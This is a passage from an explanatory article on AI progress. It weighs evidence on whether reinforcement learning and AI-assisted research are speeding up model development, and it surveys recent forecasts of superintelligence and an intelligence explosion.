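| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 were far more capable than GPT-4o, although they predicted text hardly any better. GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored lower than o1 and o3. So a developer short of new text can still make large gains by having models practise and learn from the results.

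Those gains seem to depend on what the models practise. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was based on WeirdML, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. If that is right, practice can make up for a shortage of text, but only in fields where developers have built exercises for the models to practise on.

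### Has AI already sped up AI research?

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast on certain tasks this year as in earlier years, according to a METR report described in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). METR's researchers estimate that using AI in research could account for about 80% of this speedup.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suspects that reinforcement learning explains the late-2025 speed-up in Anthropic's models better than AI doing research does. OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. They began to improve about twice as fast, and nobody attributed that to AI doing research. If Anthropic merely adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, each company has had one such speed-up, and neither is evidence that AI is accelerating its own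 development.

Surveys of AI companies' staff can't easily settle this. METR (2026) cites one estimate that AI makes researchers twice as productive and another that it makes them four times as productive, but both come from researchers judging their own work, and the original reports advise caution. Writing more code also doesn't necessarily mean getting more research done.

Even if METR's 80% figure is right, we can infer little from it about how much a lack of better-than-human data would slow progress beyond human level. Anthropic's AI systems still work with people, who can supply the judgment the systems lack, and they use techniques that people have written about extensively.

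### Forecasts for the next few years

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple extrapolation to estimate that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounded, with each speed-up helping to produce the next. This estimate corresponds to the top rows of the table of steps, where any handicap stays constant. It would be far too early if the burden of making new data grew quickly, or if nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the speed-up.

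Two months after studying the role of data in pretraining, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics. But mathematics has unusually good verifiers, so this progress is stronger evidence about the parts of AI research that a computer can check quickly than about medicine or business.

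Later that month, Patel published a discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. That isn't directly comparable with Patel's 2030, because AI could match experts in every field years before anyone used it for every job.

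Forethought expects that last stage to be short. It guesses that, once AI could learn from as few examples as people need, it would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Reed's argument that the examples don't yet exist applies most directly to this stage. But he also told Transformer that a lack of data would slow the explosion itself, because AI needs data to master research on new models.

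Some evidence from inside AI companies supports slower forecasts. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at the length of tasks, measured by how long they would take a person, that OpenAI's systems can complete with 80% reliability in the company's own research. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts had implied. Naam thinks benchmarks mislead forecasters because they favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real research is messier. If so, AI may need far more practice on such work before it can run research without people.
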